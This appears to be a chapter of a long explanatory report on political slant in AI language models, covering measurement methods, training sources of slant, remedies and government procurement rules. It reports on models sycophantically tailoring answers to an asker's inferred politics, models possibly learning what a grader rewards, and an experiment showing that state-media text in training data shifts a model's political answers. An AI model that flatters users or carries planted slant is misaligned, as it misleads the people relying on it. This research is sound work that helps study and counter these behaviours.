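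Santurkar and colleagues found that the views of the language models of the time typically differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The gap persisted even when the researchers told a model to answer as a member of a particular group. Some models fine-tuned on human ratings leaned left. The models also poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including widowed people and people aged 65 and over.

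Surveys can therefore show whose opinions a model leaves out, which a position on a left-right scale cannot. But the distance depends on both the opinions a model expresses and how much its answers vary. A model that always gave the most popular answer would have 100% in one row of the table, so it could be far from the public as a whole even though it always agreed with the largest group.

### How the answer depends on who asks

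Another problem with questionnaires and surveys is that models may adjust their answers to the person they seem to be talking to. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center questions from six models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

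When given no information about who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the larger Pew set of 1,540 questions, each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of questions. On the 293 questions that most divided the parties, that share was 75% to 82%.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took 500 of the most partisan questions and put a short sentence before each, in which the asker claimed an identity. This is how often the models' answers were closer to Democrats':

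| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When the asker claimed to be an academic studying AI, the share stayed within five points of its level with no stated identity. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models already treat an anonymous list of survey questions as coming from a researcher who wants left-leaning answers. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the responses named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. They also asked models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 very partisan questions. With no stated identity, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

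The experiment clearly shows that one sentence can reverse the direction of a measured slant, but why it does so is less certain. The sentence began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model might read as a request to answer in that role. The shift to the right was also larger than the shift to the left, partly because a model that already sides with Democrats on 77% of questions can move at most 23 percentage points further left. Törnberg and Schimmel note that models' reports of what an asker wants may not reflect what produces their answers.

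A model's score on an anonymous questionnaire is a poor guide to the answers it will give a self-described conservative. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which the measured lean also varied with the topic, the size of the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Ratings by people of different parties

In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the slant of language models' answers. They wrote 30 political questions that a user might plausibly ask and gave them to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. They showed respondents the answers side by side, without naming the models, and asked how slanted each answer was and towards which party. They also asked respondents what else they would ask a model, and added some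 of those questions to the study.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 respondents, or about 18 each. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Respondents saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. They perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on only 18 of the 30 questions.

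The most convincing part of this study is that both parties saw a slant to the left. If only Republicans had seen it, the result might have reflected their own position more than the models'. The Post's test also supports the ranking. It used the same academics' questions a year later, with newer models and a reporter instead of a panel, and again ranked Gemini as the most balanced and OpenAI's model as the most one-sided.

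The researchers also told models to be neutral and had people rate the new answers. Readers reported being more satisfied with these answers and saw less of a slant to the left in them, especially if they were Republicans. Hall told the Post that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. A developer who wants to please users therefore has a commercial reason to make its assistant balanced, at least on questions like these.

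People can call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike the facts. Westwood and his colleagues don't think this explains their results, because their questions mostly concern trade-offs between values that facts alone can't settle, and because members of both parties saw a slant. Their argument would be weaker for a more factual question, such as whether a past increase in the minimum wage cost jobs.

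Ratings also miss slant that readers don't notice. Someone who has never heard the best argument against a higher minimum wage won't notice that an answer leaves it out. A skilful one-sided answer could get better ratings than a clumsy balanced one, even though it would probably sway readers more.

### Equal help for opposing sides

The paired-prompt method tests whether a model treats opposing political sides differently. Anthropic's 2025 version has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a joke. Another language model, the grader, judges both responses in a pair on whether the tested model helped both sides equally well, whether each response acknowledged the opposing view, and whether the tested model refused.

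Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise, and another asks for an essay arguing that it should not. A model writes these two invented answers:

- The essay for a rise has four paragraphs. It cites two studies, works through a cashier's monthly budget and doesn't mention job losses.
- The essay against a rise has one paragraph and three bullet points. It cites no studies and begins by conceding that many economists disagree.

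A grader would probably score the pair like this:

| Criterion | Essay for a rise | Essay against a rise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | Detailed, with evidence | Thin, with no evidence | Pair fails |
| Opposing perspectives | Not acknowledged | Acknowledged | 1 of 2 responses |
| Refusals | None | None | 0 of 2 responses |

The model rightly fails on even-handedness, the main criterion. But its 50% on opposing perspectives would be higher than any model's score in Anthropic's test, where Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest at 46%. That average across responses hides a form of slant, because only the opponents' essay undermines its own argument. To pass on even-handedness, the model would need to give the second essay similar depth and evidence. It could then pass even if one of the studies it cited didn't exist, unless the grader noticed.

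In Anthropic's results, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%. The comparison wasn't entirely equal because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any system prompt.

Anthropic was also testing its own models against its own definition of fairness, which it had trained them to meet, and it used one of them as the main grader. Still, two competitors scored higher than Claude, and Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. It also tried other graders, including GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%. The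 disagreements between the model graders mattered most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair of responses even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are right, because models from different companies may have similar slants. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Comparing two essays is a different task, but these errors are a good reason to check some of a grader's judgments against those of people from both parties.

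Newer Claude models have scored higher on Anthropic's evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also wrote 36 pairs of its own and had a judge from outside Anthropic score the answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 passed on 34 to 36 of them. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that even a perfect score would be statistically compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

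A high overall even-handedness score can also hide a consistent slant. A model that scores 95% fails about 68 of the 1,350 pairs. If those failures are split evenly between the two sides, they are probably noise, but if all 68 favour the same side, the model has a slant on those topics. The score is the same in both cases. If the nine kinds of task are equally common, a model could fail every pair that asks for its opinion and still score 89%. A model could therefore do well on this test and still recommend the same party in nearly every election.

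The test also looks at only one response to each prompt, so it would miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

### OpenAI's charged questions

OpenAI's 2025 evaluation also varies the politics of the request, but it checks each answer for bias instead of comparing two answers. Its roughly 500 questions cover 100 topics, each in five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged versions from each side. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what part the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

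A grader, in this case GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other without a request to do so
- refusing a political question without good reason

Lower scores are better, but even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether any one model is neutral.

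The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. A neutral questionnaire would miss that a model can be balanced with a calm user but one-sided with an angry one.

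OpenAI wrote the questions, sample answers and grading rules, and used one of the tested models as the grader. It developed the evaluation partly to train its models, so a better score may partly show that the models have learned what this grader rewards.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because most of the sampled responses had nothing to do with politics. If politics came up in ChatGPT as often as in Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations (about 5.75% of the time), the rate among political responses would be below about 0.17%.

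That is still far below the 80% of one-sided answers that the Post found in OpenAI's model eight months later. Part of the gap must come from the questions, because the Post asked directly about divisive policies and limited answers to 30 words, while many political messages to chatbots are requests for news, research and help with government services. The estimate also depends on how biased a response must be to count, and OpenAI's post doesn't give that threshold. Outsiders can't check the estimate without access to OpenAI's users' conversations, though they can repeat the Post's test.

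## Where does the slant come from, and how much of it can training remove?

Some of a language model's slant comes from its pretraining text, and later training often strengthens or redirects it. Training can also remove much of the slant that tests detect. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts to raise a model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test from 82% to 98%. The same model still showed a good deal of slant on a stricter test.

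### Slant in pretraining text

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on pretraining. The researchers continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, centre or right. They then gave each model the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis. Most shifts were much smaller, and training for longer on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes.

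The slant carried over into other tasks. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets, and the right-leaning versions were stricter with left-leaning ones.

Feng and colleagues chose partisan text on purpose, but a developer can also train on it by accident. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with articles that the state had scripted or promoted. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

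To test the effect of such text, the team continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news, and ordinary web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocratic country, but after 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democracy. Scripted news had the largest effect, but it can't account for the whole change, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the answers more favourable.

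The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because their developers don't disclose what they train on. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that had nothing to do with China, the figure was about 50%, as expected from guessing.

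The team then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, commercial models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English. Countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. Together with the Llama experiment, it is good evidence that a government can influence a foreign company's model without dealing with the company.

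### What later training adds

For some kinds of slant, post-training (the stages after pretraining) seems to matter more. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it.

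The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base model favoured China about as often as it favoured other countries, but the chat model favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. A sample of seven developers is weak evidence that models generally side with their makers' countries. The change in Qwen is much stronger evidence that later training can introduce a slant, because both versions share the same pretraining.

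The paper's title goes too far, since post-training also uses data, and the study can't separate the effect of human raters from that of the examples. Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have biases that multiple-choice questions don't bring out. Their results offer slight evidence of this, because all seven base models became slightly more favourable to China when the questions were in Chinese instead of English, as one would expect if the slant of pretraining text varies with its language.

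For left-right slant, the evidence that pretraining is the source is stronger. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the later versions on eight policy issues, though its answers were less consistent. The correlation between the stances in the training data and those in the model's answers was 0.91 for the base model and 0.96 after the first round of fine-tuning. The researchers also found very similar stances in pretraining collections that barely overlap, which may help explain why models from competing companies lean the same way.

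Most likely, pretraining gives a model a weak, inconsistent political lean, and post-training makes that lean more consistent and sometimes changes its direction. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which fairly neutral base models became more left-leaning after developers trained them to follow instructions.

### Reward models

Post-training can add slant through a reward model, a second model that scores the main model's answers. People can't rate every answer the main model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human choices between pairs of answers and train the reward model to predict those choices. They then train the main model to produce answers that score highly.

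In the standard version, the difference between two scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A modest majority among raters can become a consistent slant in the model. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer that stresses the gains from a higher minimum wage, and 40% prefer one that stresses the job losses. A reward model that fits these choices scores the first answer about 0.4 higher. If training only maximized this score, the language model would give the first kind of answer every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

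Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) looked for political slant in reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, each pair on the same topic. Three open reward models, which their developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

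The raters' politics could explain that result, so the researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four data sets, covering subjects such as science and everyday facts, and three model sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the lean usually grew with model size.

The researchers tested two explanations for the lean. One was that the truthfulness data contained political claims, but the researchers found few and removed those before training. The other was that true statements and left-leaning statements happen to share a style, such as using fewer negative words. To check this, they trained a very simple model that could only pick up short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on just one of the four data sets.

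This doesn't show that the truth leans left. A language model wrote the political statements and may have worded one side's better, and many political disagreements aren't about facts. The lean also varied by topic. The reward models favoured the left on climate and labour unions but the right on taxes. On the minimum wage, the ones trained for truthfulness were close to even.

Pretraining may be part of the explanation, because a reward model starts as a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured different values from those built on Google's Gemma, and that the differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the source and amount of training data. If this also applies to party politics, a developer could recruit a balanced panel of raters and still get a slanted reward model.

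### Balancing and filtering the data

The most obvious remedy is to balance the training examples. By Ceron and colleagues' counts, left-leaning examples outnumber right-leaning ones six to one in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, and a developer could even them out by adding about 2% more examples, all right-leaning.

Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents wouldn't guarantee balance on each issue, however. Across the collections in the study, left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones dealt more with taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A model trained on equal amounts of text from each side could still learn mainly left-wing arguments about housing and right-wing arguments about tax. Ceron and colleagues didn't retrain a model on balanced data to test this.

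Adding partisan text can also make a model less accurate. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, all four partisan versions of RoBERTa were worse than the original at detecting misinformation. The original scored 88.8%, and the version further trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 86.0%. But combining the predictions of several partisan versions raised the score to 90.9%. This suggests that combining models with different slants can offset their individual mistakes, at least on a task with right answers, though running several models takes more computing power.

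A developer can also remove text. The makers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of its pretraining data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that Russian web pages on some subjects disproportionately reflect the state's view because laws such as Russia's restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda suppress the alternatives. On this argument, filtering corrects an imbalance that censorship created.

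The argument is reasonable, but filtering is hard to do well. The developers point to a list of Russian state-controlled sites from Latvia's media regulator, but such lists can miss copies on other sites. In Waight and colleagues' Chinese data, only 12% of the documents that matched state media came from known government or news sites. A filter based on the views themselves would catch more copies, but it would also remove writing by people who sincerely hold them. Feng and colleagues warn that such filtering risks censorship and can exclude people from political participation.

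### Training for even-handedness

Developers can instead leave the pretraining data alone and train the model to treat both sides alike. The best measured results come from Phan and colleagues, who looked for slant that is hard to see in a single answer because the answer can seem reasonable on its own. In one example, they asked GPT-5.5 for criticism of Christianity and of Islam. For Christianity, the model listed ten kinds of harm, including abuse, colonialism and hypocrisy. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and mostly criticised particular governments and extremist movements.

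The researchers score a model in two ways. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing are similar for matched topics from opposing sides, such as socialism and capitalism. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the answers are direct and substantial. Both are needed because a model can look balanced by hedging everything, which makes it less useful, or look helpful by enthusiastically agreeing with every request, which gives each user a slanted answer.

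Their training method works as follows:

1. For each topic, another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes one left-leaning answer and one right-leaning answer to serve as reference points.
2. The model in training writes its own answer.
3. Gemini judges where that answer falls between the two reference points, and how helpful it is.
4. The model gets a reward equal to the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score.
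5. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness alone.

Step 4 discourages hedging because it multiplies the scores for balance and helpfulness, so the reward is highest when an answer is both balanced and helpful. In an invented example, a perfectly balanced answer that avoids the question might score 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A useful answer with a slight slant might score 0.7 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.63.

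The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge for their own two measures:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Best result from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

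The last row is the most persuasive, because Anthropic wrote that test and its prompts differ substantially from the ones in training. But a model can do well on that test and still be inconsistent in tone and framing. Before training, the model scored 82% for even-handedness but only 20.9% for consistency (first row). Training raised consistency to 61.5%, which is still well short of equal treatment.

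The training also had effects the researchers hadn't directly aimed for. The model's choices between outcomes had implied a much higher value for the lives of white people than for those of other racial groups, and training brought these values much closer to equal. Its preferences on American policy also moved towards the centre.

The main risk of this method is false balance. The method rewards answers near the midpoint between two reference answers, so if the left-leaning reference is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint leans right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and checked the reference answers of several models before choosing Gemini's. They also say that the training affects only what the two sides dispute and keeps what they agree on. That doesn't help when one side disputes a well-established fact, since the midpoint between a true claim and a false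 one is partly false. Neither of the two consistency scores measures accuracy.

The matched topics also differ in ways that could justify different answers. The test pairs Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, for example, but their records differ, so an honest critic might have more to say about one than the other. A model that learned to criticise both equally would be consistent but could be less accurate. The topics are also mostly American or Western, and the training covers only single answers.

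The effect of the large companies' own training is harder to judge. OpenAI's 30% reduction in bias is between generations of its models, which differ in much more than their political training. Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits related to even-handedness, but its account includes no scores from before and after that training.

Some of the traits Anthropic specifies for Claude also have drawbacks. One is that Claude should not produce rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views or serve as political advertising. If Claude applied this strictly, it would have to refuse many of the persuasive essays required by Anthropic's own test. Another is that it isn't Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives, which could leave a user's false belief uncorrected. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, so Claude has to weigh the two instructions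 against each other.

### Instructions and steering

A system prompt is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no training. Its measured benefit depends on who is judging. In a study reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers preferred the answers that models gave when told to be neutral. But when Phan and colleagues tested Anthropic's public instructions for even-handedness on Claude models, tone and framing became more consistent while helpfulness fell by about as much, so the average of the two scores hardly changed.

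Both findings can be true. A cautious answer that sets out both views may please most readers, but Phan and colleagues' judge marks it down if the user asked for something more definite. The caution probably does little harm to a voter who wants an overview of the minimum wage debate, but it does much more to a student who has to argue one side and gets an essay full of caveats.

Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity as it writes, which avoids retraining. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes a method that uses pairs of opposed political statements. The researchers record the model's activity on each statement, find the direction that separates the two sides, and use it to make the adjustment. Because the pairs come from the Political Compass Test, a model could become more balanced on that test's 62 statements without improving much on the questions users ask.

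### Three kinds of pluralism

All these remedies need a target, and the midpoint between two parties is only one option. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three others: a model could present a range of opinions within one answer, express different opinions to different users, or vary the opinions it expresses across many answers.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, an approach similar to the reasonable pluralism that Fisher and colleagues describe. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system used several models to represent different communities and another to merge their answers.

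The best evidence for this approach is the survey by Stray and colleagues, in which liberals and conservatives gave similar approval to answers with a paragraph for each side. But this format makes answers longer and can create false balance. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025), a paper on training models to give neutral answers, lists gun regulation and school uniforms among its sensitive topics, but also alternative medicine, where giving believers and doctors equal space could do serious harm.

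A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. A user could ask how a socialist or a libertarian sees the minimum wage and get an answer that such a person would recognise. This helps people who want to understand their opponents, and it avoids the blandness of a model that never commits to a view. Telling a request from a passing remark is hard, though. If a user mentions voting Republican and the model then gives Republican answers to everything, it has become sycophantic. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, one sentence about the asker reversed the measured slant, which suggests that current models often fail to make this distinction. Developers can also fix the perspective permanently through fine-tuning, which produces a single-ideology model.

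A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would. If 70% of a country wanted a higher minimum wage, the model would support raising it in about 70% of conversations. This is useful for simulating an opinion poll, but it is a poor way to inform voters. Each user would get a single verdict, for or against the increase, with no sign that chance had decided which.

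Ordinary post-training also works against this third kind of pluralism. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared how well base models and post-trained versions of the same size estimate the views of groups of people. The post-trained versions gave far less varied answers, and their average answers were further from people's actual views. A developer who wants a model to reproduce the public's range of opinion may therefore do better to start from the base model, even though base models follow instructions less well.

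## Who decides what counts as neutral?

Anyone who wants to reduce a model's slant has to choose a target, and for most commercial models the developer chooses it. Some governments now choose one too. Since 2023 China has set political conditions on almost every model offered to its public, and since 2025 the United States has set conditions on the models its agencies buy. The Chinese rules name an ideology that models must uphold. The American rules require neutrality, but they have never defined it precisely enough for a company to know in advance whether its model complies.

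### The American rules for federal purchases

Donald Trump signed the main American text, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in July of that year. "Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender. The order tells the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
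- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Some of the complaints behind the order are reasonable. In one of its examples, a model was plainly not even-handed, because it refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made similar images celebrating people of other races.

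The order makes an exception for judgments that users can see, so a company can comply with the rule against hidden judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. A trade union's openly labelled socialist assistant might therefore pass that rule, though it would probably fail the requirement to be nonpartisan. A model presented as general-purpose but secretly instructed to favour the union would fail both.

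If a company breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the company the cost of removing the model. The order doesn't apply to models that companies sell to the public.

The president's budget office set out the details that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). At a minimum, agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and testing, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for more, including system prompts, details of content filters, any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and bias test results.

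The memo's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics, like Anthropic's, but the memo sets no minimum score for agencies to apply.

Vought also left the words "such as DEI" out of his version of the neutrality principle. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. He gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

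In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, wrote three versions of a standard contract clause based on the principles. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect, because it banned partisan judgments even when users asked for them or could see them. It also let the government test models against benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the first draft with the second, which GSA issued in June. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the final version, which took effect on 19 October.

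| Text | What it requires on ideology | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Neutrality, with DEI named as a dogma, and no hidden partisan judgments | Termination after a chance to fix the problem, with removal costs |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same, without naming DEI | Termination if the seller refuses to correct the problem |
| First GSA draft, March 2026 | Neutrality, with DEI named again, and no intentional partisan judgments at all | Suspension, or termination with uncapped removal costs |
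| Second GSA draft, June 2026 | Neutrality, without naming DEI | Removal costs only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem, with a cap |
| Final GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Suspension at any time, or termination with removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

The final clause dropped the ban on partisan judgments and most of the references to unbiased AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the revisions reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

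However, the government reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and the clause doesn't define that phrase. Suppose an official asks a model to summarise a table of wages and the model adds a sentence about the pay gap between black and white workers. One official might consider this useful context and another might consider it ideology. If the model instead added that minimum wage laws interfere with freedom of contract, the two officials might well swap positions.

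The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department sent its buyers contract templates on 20 October to enforce the unbiased AI principles, with a memo that called compliance with the White House directives mandatory. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and to a civilian agency could therefore face two standards of neutrality in the same month.

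### Rules for models offered to the public

Seven Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but not to research or internal business use. These companies must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Their models may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security or promotes separatism, among other things.

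These measures require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a service that could influence public opinion. The 2024 version of the technical standard for that assessment sets numerical pass marks, which the American rules lack:

| Test | Minimum number of questions in the bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable |
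| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The last row stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything political. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it has to give acceptable answers about them. For example, it could probably argue either side of a rise in the minimum wage. Making the case for independent trade unions would be much riskier, since Chinese law allows only one union federation, which the Communist Party leads.

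A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, fix the problem by retraining the model or taking similar steps, and report it to the authorities. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. Other laws add fines and criminal penalties.

The European Union has no comparable duty. Its AI Act doesn't require a language model to be politically neutral or to uphold any political values in its answers, so an openly partisan assistant is legal. The nearest provision classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote. Such systems need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A general-purpose assistant that slants its answers by accident falls outside this category, because its makers don't intend it to sway voters.

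A separate European law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. They must undergo independent audits, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A chatbot built into such a platform could come under these rules, but the law leaves companies to decide what counts as a balanced answer.

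### What developers require of their own models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In the 2025 versions, the default is an objective point of view. On a disputed topic, a model should fairly describe the significant views, particularly those that reliable evidence supports. It also may not pursue its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by leaving out certain viewpoints.

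Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across deep political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. The constitution also warns against false balance and says Claude should state clear evidence plainly, even when some people won't welcome it.

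xAI, which makes Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. A version from that July told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the second instruction within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages. A later version told Grok to take a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint on political questions, even if a user demanded a partisan answer.

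The three companies therefore use similar words for different standards. OpenAI and Anthropic both define a fair answer mainly by the range of views it covers. In its July prompt, xAI instead told the model to treat one group of sources as slanted, which changes what counts as neutral before the model has looked at any evidence. If most newspapers in a country reported that a rise in the minimum wage had led to few job losses, a model with that instruction might discount the reports because of where they appeared.

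The documents also differ in how much they prove. A system prompt is the text the model receives, so publishing it lets outsiders see changes in wording, although a company can alter it overnight. The Model Spec and the constitution describe the companies' aims, and outsiders have to test the models to find out how far the companies achieve them. A user who finds a slanted answer can complain or switch to another product, but none of these documents gives users a right to a correction.

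Federal purchasing gives the documents more force. An American agency can ask for system prompts and bias tests and make payment conditional on them, so a seller that misdescribes its model's politics could lose a contract. This disclosure may be more useful than the neutrality principle itself, because an official can check its accuracy without first deciding what neutrality means.

### Can an official definition be neutral?

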